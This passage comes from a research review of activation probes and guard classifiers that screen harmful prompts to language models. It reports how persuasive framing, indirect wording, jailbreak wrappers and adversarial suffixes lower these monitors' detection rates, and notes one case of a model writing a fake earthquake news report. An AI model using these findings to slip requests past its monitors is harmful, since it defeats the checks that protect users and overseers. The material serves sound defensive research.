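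In these measurements, wording, harm readings and compliance change together in Gemma. Karne did not alter Gemma's activations, so the results do not establish that a lower harm reading makes the model comply.

### Steering a guard towards bluntness

Karne did alter the activations of Qwen3Guard. The explicitness direction at a given layer is the average difference between the blunt and indirect versions of the same request:

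*e* = average of [*h*(blunt) − *h*(indirect)]

Karne computed *e* from half of the requests, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it to the activations of the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered. At α = 1, the added vector equals the average difference in activations between an indirect request and its blunt version. The text stayed the same, so any change in the verdict came from the added vector. For comparison, Karne repeated the test with *e* after removing the part that lies along the guard's harm direction, with a direction computed from indirect and blunt versions of 450 harmless prompts, and with random directions of the same length. The table gives the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged.

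| α | Explicitness direction | Harm direction removed | From harmless prompts | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random directions had almost no effect, so the guard was not simply reacting to disturbed activations. The most telling comparison is the direction from harmless prompts, which captures the difference between blunt and indirect wording but comes from text with no harmful content. It still took the flag rate to 96%, and it raised the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, slightly more than the 3.3 from the direction based on harmful requests. This suggests that the apparent harm direction in Qwen3Guard partly represents bluntness.

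At α = 1, the version without the harm direction left the harm reading almost unchanged but still raised the flag rate to 85%, so the guard uses something beyond that direction. Karne cautions that the remainder could still include information about harm, because removing a single difference of means does not remove everything a model represents about harm.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Karne pushed at eight layers, and since each layer adds to the activation it receives, the pushes accumulate. At α = 1, the activations at later layers have probably moved further than they would after a real change of wording. The test used one guard and only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests the same push would make the guard flag. It shows that changing the activations this way can flip the guard's verdict, but not that explicitness is the main reason the guard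 misses indirect requests.

### Training on paired rewordings

If a guard has learned to associate bluntness with harm, different training examples might break the association. Karne fine-tuned versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested them on the other 197, resetting each version's threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts. The versions differed in the wording of the harmful examples and in the choice of harmless ones. In the table, "three wordings" means that each example appeared in indirect, direct and blunt form. "Answered caught" is recall on the 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. The last two columns give average recall on 24 outside test sets and on the five of them that use persuasion.

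| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Answered caught | False alarms, indirect harmless | False alarms, XSTest | Outside recall | Persuasion recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts, OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |
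| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, alarming words, distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

Training on harmful requests in three wordings almost completely solved the original problem but created another. All the indirect text in the training data was harmful, so the guard learned to associate indirect wording with harm. It flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts after Karne made them indirect, compared with 0.7% of the same prompts in their original form. Also rewriting the harmless training prompts in three wordings reduced this to 1.1%, while recall on answered requests fell only to 89%.

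Fine-tuning also made the guard more likely to flag harmless prompts containing alarming words. The original guard flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain words such as "kill". After fine-tuning on harmful requests in their original wording, it flagged 13.7%, because such words appeared in the harmful examples but hardly ever in the ordinary ones. Probes have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues' results on XSTest show it, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

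The usual remedy for such false alarms is to add harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench, and the guard then missed many more harmful requests. Many of the added prompts raise a sensitive subject indirectly, as persuasive attacks do, but all are labeled "safe". The guard learned to discount that style whether or not the request was harmful. When the harmful examples appeared only in their original wording, none of them countered this effect, and recall on answered requests fell to 4%. When they appeared in three wordings, that recall stayed at 91%, but recall on persuasion fell from 36% to 4%. Testing only on held-out requests from the same collections would not have revealed this loss.

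A more successful remedy used 450 harmless prompts containing alarming words, each in three wordings. Adding them to the harmless rewordings lowered false alarms on XSTest from 9.4% to 6.8%. Karne then added distillation, a penalty for changing the guard's verdicts on harmless text:

loss = −log *p*(correct verdict) + *I* × Σₖ *s*ₖ (log *s*ₖ − log *t*ₖ)

Here *s*ₖ is the probability that the guard being trained gives to verdict *k*, *t*ₖ is the original guard's probability, and *I* is 1 for harmless examples and 0 for harmful ones. With only two verdicts, moving a harmless prompt from a 10% to a 30% probability of "unsafe" would add a penalty of about 0.15, and leaving it at 10% would add none. Distillation reduced false alarms on XSTest to 4.8%, but recall on persuasion was 23%, compared with 36% without the alarming-word prompts and the penalty.

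Training on both kinds of examples in three wordings raised recall on the answered requests among Karne's own rewordings from 24% to 89%, but raised average recall on the outside sets only from 44% to 55%. Claude had written most of the indirect examples in both training and testing, which may have made the held-out requests easier. Still, the original guard caught only 68% of those requests even when Karne allowed it to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, so a looser threshold could not have matched the training.

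The same training worked on Llama Guard 3, with larger side effects. Training on harmful requests in three wordings raised its recall on answered requests from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of indirect harmless prompts. Adding harmless rewordings cut this to 1.3%. The false alarm rate on XSTest was then 30%, and adding the alarming-word prompts and distillation lowered it to 13%.

Karne concludes that a style of wording becomes a shortcut when it appears under only one label. Guards that judge replies have a similar problem with refusal phrases. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that in two common training sets, such phrases in replies to harmful prompts appeared almost only under the "unharmful" label. Inserting one into a harmful reply could make a guard classify it as harmless.

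Another approach is to train a guard to give paraphrases the same score, without using harm labels. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this for guards that judge model replies. For the larger Llama Guard 3, paraphrasing changed the verdict 25% of the time on average, down from 45%. But a guard can also become consistent by rating everything safe. When trained to match the average score of each group of paraphrases, the guards drifted towards rating everything safe and lost accuracy, so Pinneri and Louizos chose a more cautious target. Karne's labelled pairs penalise this directly, since a guard that rates everything safe gets every harmful example wrong.

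Karne did not retrain any probes or Latent Guard. The nearest evidence that better examples also help probes comes from prompt injection, in which text an AI agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) added harmless counterparts of the attacks to their probes' training data. Across six models, false alarms on harmless text formatted like an attack fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. False alarms stayed low in applications outside the training data, but detection there varied with the model and the method of setting the threshold.

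## What monitors read, and what they catch beyond the model's own refusal

A monitor that uses the protected model's activations can miss an answered request in two ways. Its score may follow the model's decision, so any request the model is willing to answer scores low. Or the score may reflect a judgment of harm that was too low, as when softer wording lowered Gemma's harm reading. Karne's results fit both explanations. Mishra and colleagues built tests to tell them apart, and measured how much each monitor catches compared with the model's own refusal.

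The tests covered 38 activation monitors on each of fifteen open models with up to 32 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2. The monitors include Latent Guard and a variant of it that rescales the activations and skips the earliest layers. The others are linear probes, small neural-network probes and four refusal directions. Each monitor uses activations from either the last instruction token or the last template token, and most come in several versions trained on different amounts of data.

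To test what the scores track, Mishra and colleagues used the 1,048 prompts for which they had recorded every model's refusals. They assembled another 2,248 prompts, whose wording suggests the wrong label, to test detection.

| Rewording | Label | Prompts | Refused by the median model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface changes such as slang, dialect and misspelling | Harmful | 662 | 65% |
| Persuasive framing | Harmful | 750 | 5% |
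| Jailbreak-style wrapper | Harmful | 300 | 24% |
| Jailbreak-style wrapper | Harmless | 300 | 4% |
| Alarming words | Harmless | 236 | 4% |

They made the last group themselves by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 change one or two words in ordinary instructions, which gave prompts such as "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination". Claude Opus 5.5 checked that the request was still the same and still harmless.

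### What detection accuracy leaves open

An activation monitor's score can reflect both the model's judgment of the request and its plan to refuse. Mishra and colleagues call the monitor faithful if the judgment dominates. If the plan dominates, the monitor repeats the model's mistakes. A persuasive argument that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the score, and a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses gets a high score.

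Accuracy on ordinary prompts cannot show whether a monitor relies more on the model's judgment of the request or on its plan to comply or refuse. On plainly worded prompts from the same sources as the training data, a monitor that only copied the median model's refusals would catch 94% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. The activation monitors all ranked these prompts almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 at both token positions. Much simpler methods also did well. A TF-IDF classifier, which uses only words and word pairs and gives more weight to distinctive ones, reached 0.96 to 0.98.

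### Controlling for how often other models refuse

To test whether a monitor reads the model's decision, one could take only harmful prompts, so that the harm label is constant, and check whether the monitor's score is higher for the ones the model refused. Latent Guard at the last instruction token had an AUROC of 0.71 on this comparison, but a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same 200 examples reached 0.62 without any access to the model. Blatant requests look more harmful and also draw more refusals, so any harm score will follow refusals to some extent, even if it doesn't read the decision.

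Mishra and colleagues therefore calculate the share of the other models that refuse each prompt, called the consensus, and compare only prompts with the same consensus. Suppose half of the other models refuse each of two harmful prompts, while Gemma-3-12B refuses one and answers the other. If Gemma's score is consistently higher for the refused prompt in such pairs, the score probably contains information specific to Gemma's decision.

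They also fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁ · harm label + β₂ · score + β₃ · consensus

The odds of refusal change by a factor of exp(β₂) when the score rises by one standard deviation and the harm label and consensus stay the same. The table gives medians for Latent Guard over the fifteen models.

| Link between Latent Guard's score and the model's refusal | Last instruction token | Last template token |
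|---|---|---|
| AUROC for refusal, harmful prompts | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The same, at equal consensus | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| AUROC for refusal, harmless prompts | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| The same, at equal consensus | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Change in odds of refusal, without consensus | × 2.4 | × 13 |
| The same, with consensus | × 1.15 | × 4.9 |

At the last instruction token, consensus accounts for most of the link, and the remaining factor of 1.15 is close to that for the TF-IDF classifier. At the last template token, the link remains strong after controlling for consensus. The control works least well on harmless prompts at the last instruction token, where it does not lower the AUROC. Six models, mostly ones that refuse readily, still gave higher scores there to the harmless prompts they refused themselves.

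Consensus is also an imperfect control because it counts how many models refuse a prompt but does not measure how close the others came to refusing. On the reworded prompts, Llama Guard 3 had a factor of about 1.9 even with consensus included, compared with 1.4 for Latent Guard at the instruction token. Llama Guard 3 takes no input from the protected model, so a factor above 1 does not prove that a score depends on the model's decision.

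### Comparing two models that disagree

The disagreement statistic avoids this problem. For models A and B, it uses only the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and π(B) the AUROC with which B's score predicts B's refusals. Then

disagreement statistic = π(A) + π(B) − 1

B answers every prompt here that A refuses. A text guard gives a prompt the same score whichever model it protects, so the better its scores predict A's refusals, the worse they predict B's. The two AUROCs therefore add up to 1, and the statistic is exactly zero. If each model's score follows that model's own decision, both AUROCs are high and the statistic is positive.

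Four invented requests show the calculation:

| Request | Model A | Model B | Text guard's score | Reading from A | Reading from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Refuses | Answers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Answers | Refuses | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Answers | Refuses | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Pairing each request that A refuses with each that A answers gives four pairs. The text guard scores the refused request higher in every pair except that of requests 2 and 3, so π(A) is 0.75. For B's refusals, the same scores order only that pair correctly, so π(B) is 0.25. The statistic is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. Readings from the models' own activations order all four pairs correctly for A and three for B, so the statistic is 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75.

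Real decision readings score lower than this. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, the probability that the reply opens with a refusal word scored a median of 0.45 on the prompts with recorded refusals and 0.49 on the reworded ones, over 78 pairs of models. These scores are well below 1 because the refusal labels depend on the whole reply and are often wrong on prompts where models disagree. The medians exclude OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen2.5-3B because most of their refusal labels on such prompts were wrong.

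The disagreement statistic does not measure tendencies to refuse that all the models share, and these may be large. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports how often 150 small models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts after the same safety training. The correlation between these rates was 0.984 for two copies of the same pretrained model, 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same data, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. So even models trained on identical data differ somewhat in which prompts they fail to refuse, and the disagreement statistic depends on such differences. But a correlation of 0.779 means that much of the models' behavior is shared, though models from different developers, with different safety training, may share less. A low statistic therefore shows that a score reflects little that is specific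 to one model's decision, but it does not show how much the score reflects what the models have in common.

### The position and depth at which the decision appears

On the prompts with recorded refusals, Latent Guard's statistic was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. The gap was larger on the reworded prompts, at 0.05 and 0.42. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which are clearly harmful or clearly harmless underneath, so models differ mainly in whether a framing or wrapper works on them. None of the 19 monitors at the instruction token exceeded about 0.15 on these prompts. Even refusal directions, which are built to detect the model's decision, detected little of it there, but they reached 0.44 to 0.48 at the template token. The results support Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different signals, and extend it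 to more models.

One harmless prompt asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the template token, matching the model's mistaken refusal.

What a score measures depends on the layer as well as the token position. When Mishra and colleagues computed Latent Guard's score at each layer at the last template token, the statistic was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of the layers and 0.23 to 0.26 in the last 30%. On the reworded prompts, the statistic began to rise 40% to 50% of the way through the model, and at the same depth the score began to catch more harmful prompts than the model's refusal did. Scores from earlier layers at the template token were as independent of the decision as scores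 at the instruction token. No single layer at either position gave a score that was both independent of the decision and better than the refusal at catching harmful prompts.

### Detection at the refusal's own false-alarm rate

Mishra and colleagues then compared how many harmful reworded prompts each monitor caught with how many the model itself refused. They set each monitor's threshold to match the false-alarm rate of the model's own refusals, typically about 4.5%.

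The comparison includes three classifiers that use only the text as input and train on the same examples as the probes. One is the TF-IDF classifier, and the other two use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate small model produces to represent a text's meaning. The table shows medians over the fifteen models, with the gain over refusal in percentage points.

| Monitor | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | Gain over refusal |
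|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% | – |
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 100 | 0.62 | 22.5% | −10.2 |
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 2,000 | 0.65 | 24.1% | −9.2 |
| Linear probe, instruction token | 2,000 | 0.81 | 31.5% | −2.0 |
| Neural-network probe, instruction token | 2,000 | 0.81 | 36.0% | +2.2 |
| Latent Guard, template token | 100 | 0.78 | 43.9% | +7.4 |
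| TF-IDF classifier | 2,000 | 0.75 | 23.9% | −11.7 |
| Embeddings with logistic regression | 2,000 | 0.79 | 32.7% | −0.4 |
| Embeddings with a neural network | 2,000 | 0.81 | 34.9% | +1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Its own training | 0.81 | 39.5% | +6.8 |

Each median can come from a different model, so the median gains do not equal the differences between the median catch rates. The median refusal rate of 32.1% comes from Gemma-3-27B, the median catch rate of 43.9% for Latent Guard at the template token comes from Gemma-3-4B, and the median gain of 7.4 points comes from Qwen2.5-7B. Subtracting the refusal rate from the catch rate would give 11.8 points, which overstates the typical gain.

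At the instruction token, the published version of Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusal in 13 models and did not clearly beat it in any. When the same calculation, with the same 200 examples, was applied at the template token, it beat the refusal in 12 models and did worse in none. Training Latent Guard on 20 times as much data barely improved it at the instruction token. Probes benefited more from the extra data, but roughly tied with the refusal and with the embedding classifiers. An operator who wanted to detect only what these probes detect could therefore do about as well overall by classifying the prompt's text.

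Sadhu and colleagues found a similar tie when they tested an activation score on eleven collections, each time leaving the tested collection out of training. The score and a TF-IDF classifier both averaged an AUROC of 0.728, but their results differed widely on some collections. On regulatory cases, the activation score reached 0.783 and TF-IDF only 0.523, while on legal questions TF-IDF reached 0.865 and the activation score only 0.549.

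The text of the reworded prompts also contains more evidence of harm than any of the activation monitors extracted. Mishra and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text with a probability. Given a written definition of harm and a few examples, Jev caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts, about 30 percentage points more than the monitored model's own refusals did. Jev's developer has not published its size or training data, and every score requires a call to an outside service, so it serves as a reference point rather than an alternative that needs similar resources.

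### Splitting a gain into misses and catches

A monitor can catch more than the refusal only by flagging harmful prompts that the model answered, and it loses ground whenever it misses one that the model refused. Let *R* be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, *h*(refused) the monitor's recall on those, and *h*(answered) its recall on the rest. The gain is then

gain = (1 − *R*) × *h*(answered) − *R* × (1 − *h*(refused))

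Latent Guard at the last template token shows how much the result depends on the model:

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (*R*) | 32.5% | 63.7% |
| Recall on refused prompts | 95% | 88% |
| Recall on answered prompts | 24% | 12% |
| Added by catching answered prompts | 0.675 × 0.24 = 16.2 points | 0.363 × 0.12 = 4.4 points |
| Lost by missing refused prompts | 0.325 × 0.05 = 1.6 points | 0.637 × 0.12 = 7.6 points |
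| Gain over refusal | +14.6 points | −3.2 points |

Llama-3-8B refused more of the reworded harmful prompts than any other model, so the monitor had fewer answered prompts to catch and more refused prompts to miss. Rounding explains the small differences between the calculated gains and the reported gains of 14.7 and −3.1 points. Using the medians for all fifteen models, the formula gives 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, or about 10 points. The reported median is 7.4 points; the results differ because these medians also come from different models.

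The monitors that did well still caught a larger share of the prompts the model refused than of those it answered. At the template token, their recall on refused prompts was 4.1 to 6.4 times their recall on answered ones, a wider gap than Karne found for activation monitors on indirect requests. For Llama Guard 3, the ratio was 4.2. Jev caught 92% of the refused prompts and 52% of the answered ones, a ratio of about 1.8.

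### Latent Guard against Llama Guard 3

Zhao and colleagues described Latent Guard as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 across jailbreak methods. That result did not replicate in Mishra and colleagues' tests, where Llama Guard 3 beat the published Latent Guard on all fifteen models. Llama Guard 3's AUROC was 0.186 higher over all reworded prompts and 0.119 higher on persuasive ones, and it caught 17.1 percentage points more of the harmful prompts at a matched false-alarm rate.

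Differences in thresholds probably explain much of the conflict. The original comparison used each monitor's own verdicts, and Llama Guard 3 misses many persuasively framed requests at its default threshold. Mishra and colleagues found that of the requests it flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when they were framed persuasively. But its scores still ranked requests almost as well, since no type of rewording lowered its AUROC by more than 0.03. The matched comparison uses a lower threshold, which catches many of the missed requests.

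Latent Guard's problem was that its scores ranked requests poorly. Its published threshold also did little better than guessing at separating harmful from harmless requests inside the same kinds of jailbreak wrapper. The share of harmful requests it missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model. Random flagging would give 1, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50.

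Latent Guard beat Llama Guard 3 on the indirect requests in Karne's study, which used a version with examples from WildGuardMix and only a selected band of layers. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the original caught 22.5% of harmful prompts, while the variant that rescales activations and skips the earliest layers caught 28.7%. Part of Latent Guard's weakness therefore seems to come from how the published version combines layers.

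### Evidence that the better monitors copy the decision

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the template-token monitors outperform the model's own refusal because they measure the same decision more finely, so they also detect cases where the model almost refused.

Latent Guard's construction suggests this, because the difference between its two averages at the template token is close to a refusal direction. When Mishra and colleagues compared Latent Guard with an ordinary refusal direction built from the same examples, the two typically differed by only 0.3 points in the share of harmful prompts they caught.

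Across the 38 monitors, those that followed the decision more closely gained more over the refusal. Every monitor with a disagreement statistic of at least 0.25 had a median gain of 4 to 10 points. The others all had a statistic of about 0.18 or less, and none gained more than about 3 points. The rank correlation between the statistic and the gain was 0.83, excluding the eight refusal directions. Token position explains part of this correlation, which was lower among monitors at the instruction token (0.43) and among those at the template token (0.63). The probability of a refusal word at the start of the reply had the highest statistic but caught slightly fewer harmful prompts than the refusal, so following the decision closely does not guarantee a gain. Llama Guard 3 and Jev show that other kinds of monitor can gain without following it closely.

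Adding training data was another way to test whether a probe at the template token reads a judgment of harm or the model's decision whether to comply. More examples with harm labels should improve the probe if it reads a judgment of harm. If it does well by reading the decision, those examples may train it to rely less on that signal.

| Examples per class, linear probe at the template token | Disagreement statistic | Gain over refusal |
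|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | +8.2 points |
| 500 | 0.18 | +3.2 points |
| 2,000 | 0.12 | −2.5 points |

The probe got worse as it became less dependent on the decision. Latent Guard, which uses class averages, stayed at +7.4 points even with 2,000 examples per class. This fits the authors' explanation, but the content of the extra examples could also matter. The harmless ones came largely from collections of alarming but innocent requests, a kind of prompt the larger probe handled very well. None of the collections was built around harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, which it handled badly. A different selection of labelled examples might have changed the result, as it did when Karne retrained Qwen3Guard.

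An outside language model reviewed 135 replies that phrase matching had counted as answers to harmful reworded prompts. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals whose wording was not on the phrase list. Much of a monitor's apparent gain over the model's own refusal may therefore come from catching refusals that the phrase list missed.

However, the 135 replies were sampled from all supposed answers, not just those that the template-token monitor flagged. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of only twelve flagged replies that the first-token probability had missed. Two were refusals in different wording, about half were hedged or sanitised, and three or four complied outright. In one of these, Llama-3-8B wrote a fake news report predicting an earthquake in Tokyo. Twelve openings are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the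 monitor catches some real compliance as well as near-refusals.

### Persuasive framing and alarming words

The overall figures don't show how much results vary by kind of prompt. The median model refused 65% of harmful prompts with surface changes, and most monitors at the instruction token caught fewer, between 30% and 62%. Under persuasive framing, refusal caught only 4.7%, and most activation monitors caught more, up to 26% at the instruction token. A monitor that does worse than refusal overall can therefore still help with kinds of harmful prompts that the model rarely refuses.

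A linear probe on the protected model's activations detected persuasive prompts better than an embedding classifier that read only the text. With both trained on the same 2,000 examples per class, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher, and the difference was clear in all fifteen models. But Gemma-3-12B answered 411 of the 750 persuasive prompts without a flag from Latent Guard at either position or from Llama Guard 3, and Qwen3-8B answered 568. Gemma's 411 included the persuasive invoice request, which the 2,000-example probe also missed.

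The other exception involves harmless prompts with alarming wording. When Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds using only the 236 prompts of this kind, probes with 2,000 examples per class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusal did. The embedding classifier with a neural network gained only 3.4 points from the same examples, and Llama Guard 3 gained 3.1. The probes had learned to give alarming but harmless prompts low scores, so a low threshold flagged as few of them as the model refused and still caught many harmful prompts. Most of these probes depended little on the model's decision, which makes this the study's best result for a faithful monitor.

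The same threshold was far too low for harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. At the instruction token, the linear probe flagged 59% of them, while the median model refused 4%. One of these requests was a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, placed inside a fictitious system upgrade. With a threshold set on these requests instead, the probe caught 7.9 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts than the model's own refusal did.

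How much this matters to an operator depends on how often such harmless requests occur. With the threshold set on plainly worded prompts, at about 1% false alarms, the 2,000-example probe flagged 72% of the persuasive and 79% of the jailbreak-style harmful prompts that the model had answered. It also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. If those made up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall false-alarm rate would be

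0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 35% ≈ 1.3%

The probe looks much more useful by this calculation than in the main comparison. But the plainly worded prompts came from the same sources as the probe's training data, and real traffic is more varied. When its threshold was set on real conversations, Karne's linear probe missed most of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

### Refusal labels and untested probes

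The refusal labels, which come from phrase matching, are the weakest part of the evidence. When Joad and colleagues validated phrase matching, it agreed with human readers on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for the WildGuard classifier. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) found that two common phrase lists caught only 4% to 5% of the replies that people had marked as noncompliant in a large instruction dataset. That figure is not an estimate of the error here, because their broader definition of noncompliance includes replies saying that a question has no answer in the given text.

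In the audit of harmful reworded prompts, the labels were wrong in both directions. Under surface changes, all 45 supposed refusals that the outside model read were real. Under persuasive framing, only 17 of 39 were, and the others often apologized and then gave partial help. Overall, better labels would probably raise the refusal's catch rate, since the list missed many refusals. That would make the instruction-token monitors look worse by comparison and shrink the gains at the template token. Mishra and colleagues say that judging full replies could also overturn their interpretation, for instance if it showed that most of the answered prompts flagged by template-token monitors had received real help.

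The results also come from only two token positions, so every monitor in the study could miss a judgment of harm spread over several tokens. This matters in practice because *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that production probes use several positions, through attention or by taking high values across tokens. The paper also found that appending a short instruction to classify the user's input raised a single-position probe's AUROC on unfamiliar data by up to about 0.04, and that multi-position probes improved too.

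Such probes have had trouble in other studies. Karne's attention probe had difficulty with indirect requests. Schwarz's main probe, which takes the highest value of each activation entry across a request's tokens, had difficulty with harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. Neither study measured the disagreement statistic, so we don't know whether these probes follow the model's decision or a judgment of harm that is sometimes wrong.

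## Jailbreak wrappers, adversarial suffixes and encoded text

Many jailbreaks add text around a harmful request or disguise its characters instead of rewording it. How such a change can affect a reading of the model's activations depends on where it is made, because in an ordinary language model the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

| Change to the prompt | Activations on the words of the request | Activation at the last template token |
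|---|---|---|
| Wrapper before the request | Can change | Can change |
| Suffix after the request | Stay the same | Can change |
| Reply opening supplied by the attacker (prefilling) | Stay the same | Stays the same, but no longer determines the first word |
| Encoded or misspelled request | Can change, since the tokens differ | Can change |

### Wrapped requests at the final token

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) measured how wrappers affect probes that use only the prompt's final token. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch's harm network and were trained only on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. Doda created 900 wrapped prompts by placing unwrapped requests from SORRY-Bench inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes flagged.

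| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful requests in wrappers | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The plain and wrapped prompts contain the same requests, so the drop comes from the wrappers. A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flag 23% to 36% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When Doda widened the probe's hidden layer from 64 to 1,024 units, detection of wrapped requests rose to 78.0% for Llama but fell to 55.7% for OLMo3.

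The probe's first layer reduces each activation to 64 numbers and ignores any difference between prompts that these numbers do not reflect. Let *d* be the average difference between the wrapped prompts the probe missed and plain harmless ones. The share of *d* that the probe can use is

visible share = |part of *d* within the probe's 64 dimensions|² / |*d*|²

This share was 2.4% to 3.5%, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. A random direction in these models' 4,096 dimensions would have a visible share of about 1.6%. So the missed prompts differ from harmless ones, but mostly in ways the probe does not detect. Some of that difference must come from the wrapper text rather than the harm.

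### Evidence earlier in the prompt

Doda next applied the same probe at every token. In 279 of the missed prompts, the original request appeared word for word inside the wrapper, and the probe's highest score within the request always exceeded its threshold. For Llama, that score averaged 0.998, while the score at the final token averaged 0.174. The evidence of harm seems to be present at the request but gone by the final token.

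But taking the highest score over all tokens also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt, and for Llama the highest scores on these prompts averaged 0.998 too. A high score somewhere in a request is therefore not a sign of harm. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so its scores at other positions may mean little.

Better evidence comes from a second detector that models the whole sequence of activations. It first reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers, using the directions along which the training activations vary most. It then uses two hidden Markov models, one fitted to plain harmful prompts and one to plain harmless prompts. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between unobserved states, two in this case. Each state has its own typical activations, and there is a fixed chance of switching between states at each token. For a prompt with *T* tokens and reduced activations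 *z*₁ to *z*_T,

score = [log *p*(*z*₁ … *z*_T | harmful) − log *p*(*z*₁ … *z*_T | harmless)] / *T*

If a ten-token prompt has a log-probability of −210 under the harmful model and −225 under the harmless one, its score is 1.5. Dividing by the number of tokens, *T*, keeps prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

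| Model | Wrapped requests flagged | Final-token misses recovered | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The sequence model catches more wrapped requests than the final-token probe and raises fewer false alarms. However, every wrapped prompt in the test was harmful, and XSTest consists of short questions without wrappers, so the sequence model may be partly detecting the wrappers. This risk is real because the linear probe tested by Mishra and colleagues often flagged harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. Doda offers the sequence model as a way to diagnose final-token probes, not as a finished detector.

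### Causal tracing and SALO

An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to a reader, that an automated search appends to a request to make the model comply. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called SALO to detect such attacks without training on them. They first looked for where in a prompt refusal starts.

The researchers used causal tracing on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" They ran the model on the bomb prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the cake prompt, replaced the activations at one token in three neighbouring layers with the saved ones, and checked whether the model now refused.

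Replacing activations before the differing word had no effect, because they were identical in both runs. Replacing them at the harmful word could cause a refusal even in early layers, while replacing them at the next token did so only in the middle layers. The effect then faded over later tokens and partly returned at the last one. Forty pairs of prompts showed the same general pattern. In a larger test on Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the activations just after the harmful word caused a refusal more than 60% of the time at the best layers, compared with about 30% at the final token.

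Hu and colleagues call this pattern the refusal trajectory, but the experiment shows only that the copied activations are enough to make the model refuse. Those activations might encode that the request concerns a bomb without encoding refusal itself, and later layers could then produce the refusal. Zhao and colleagues' harm direction also made models refuse harmless instructions.

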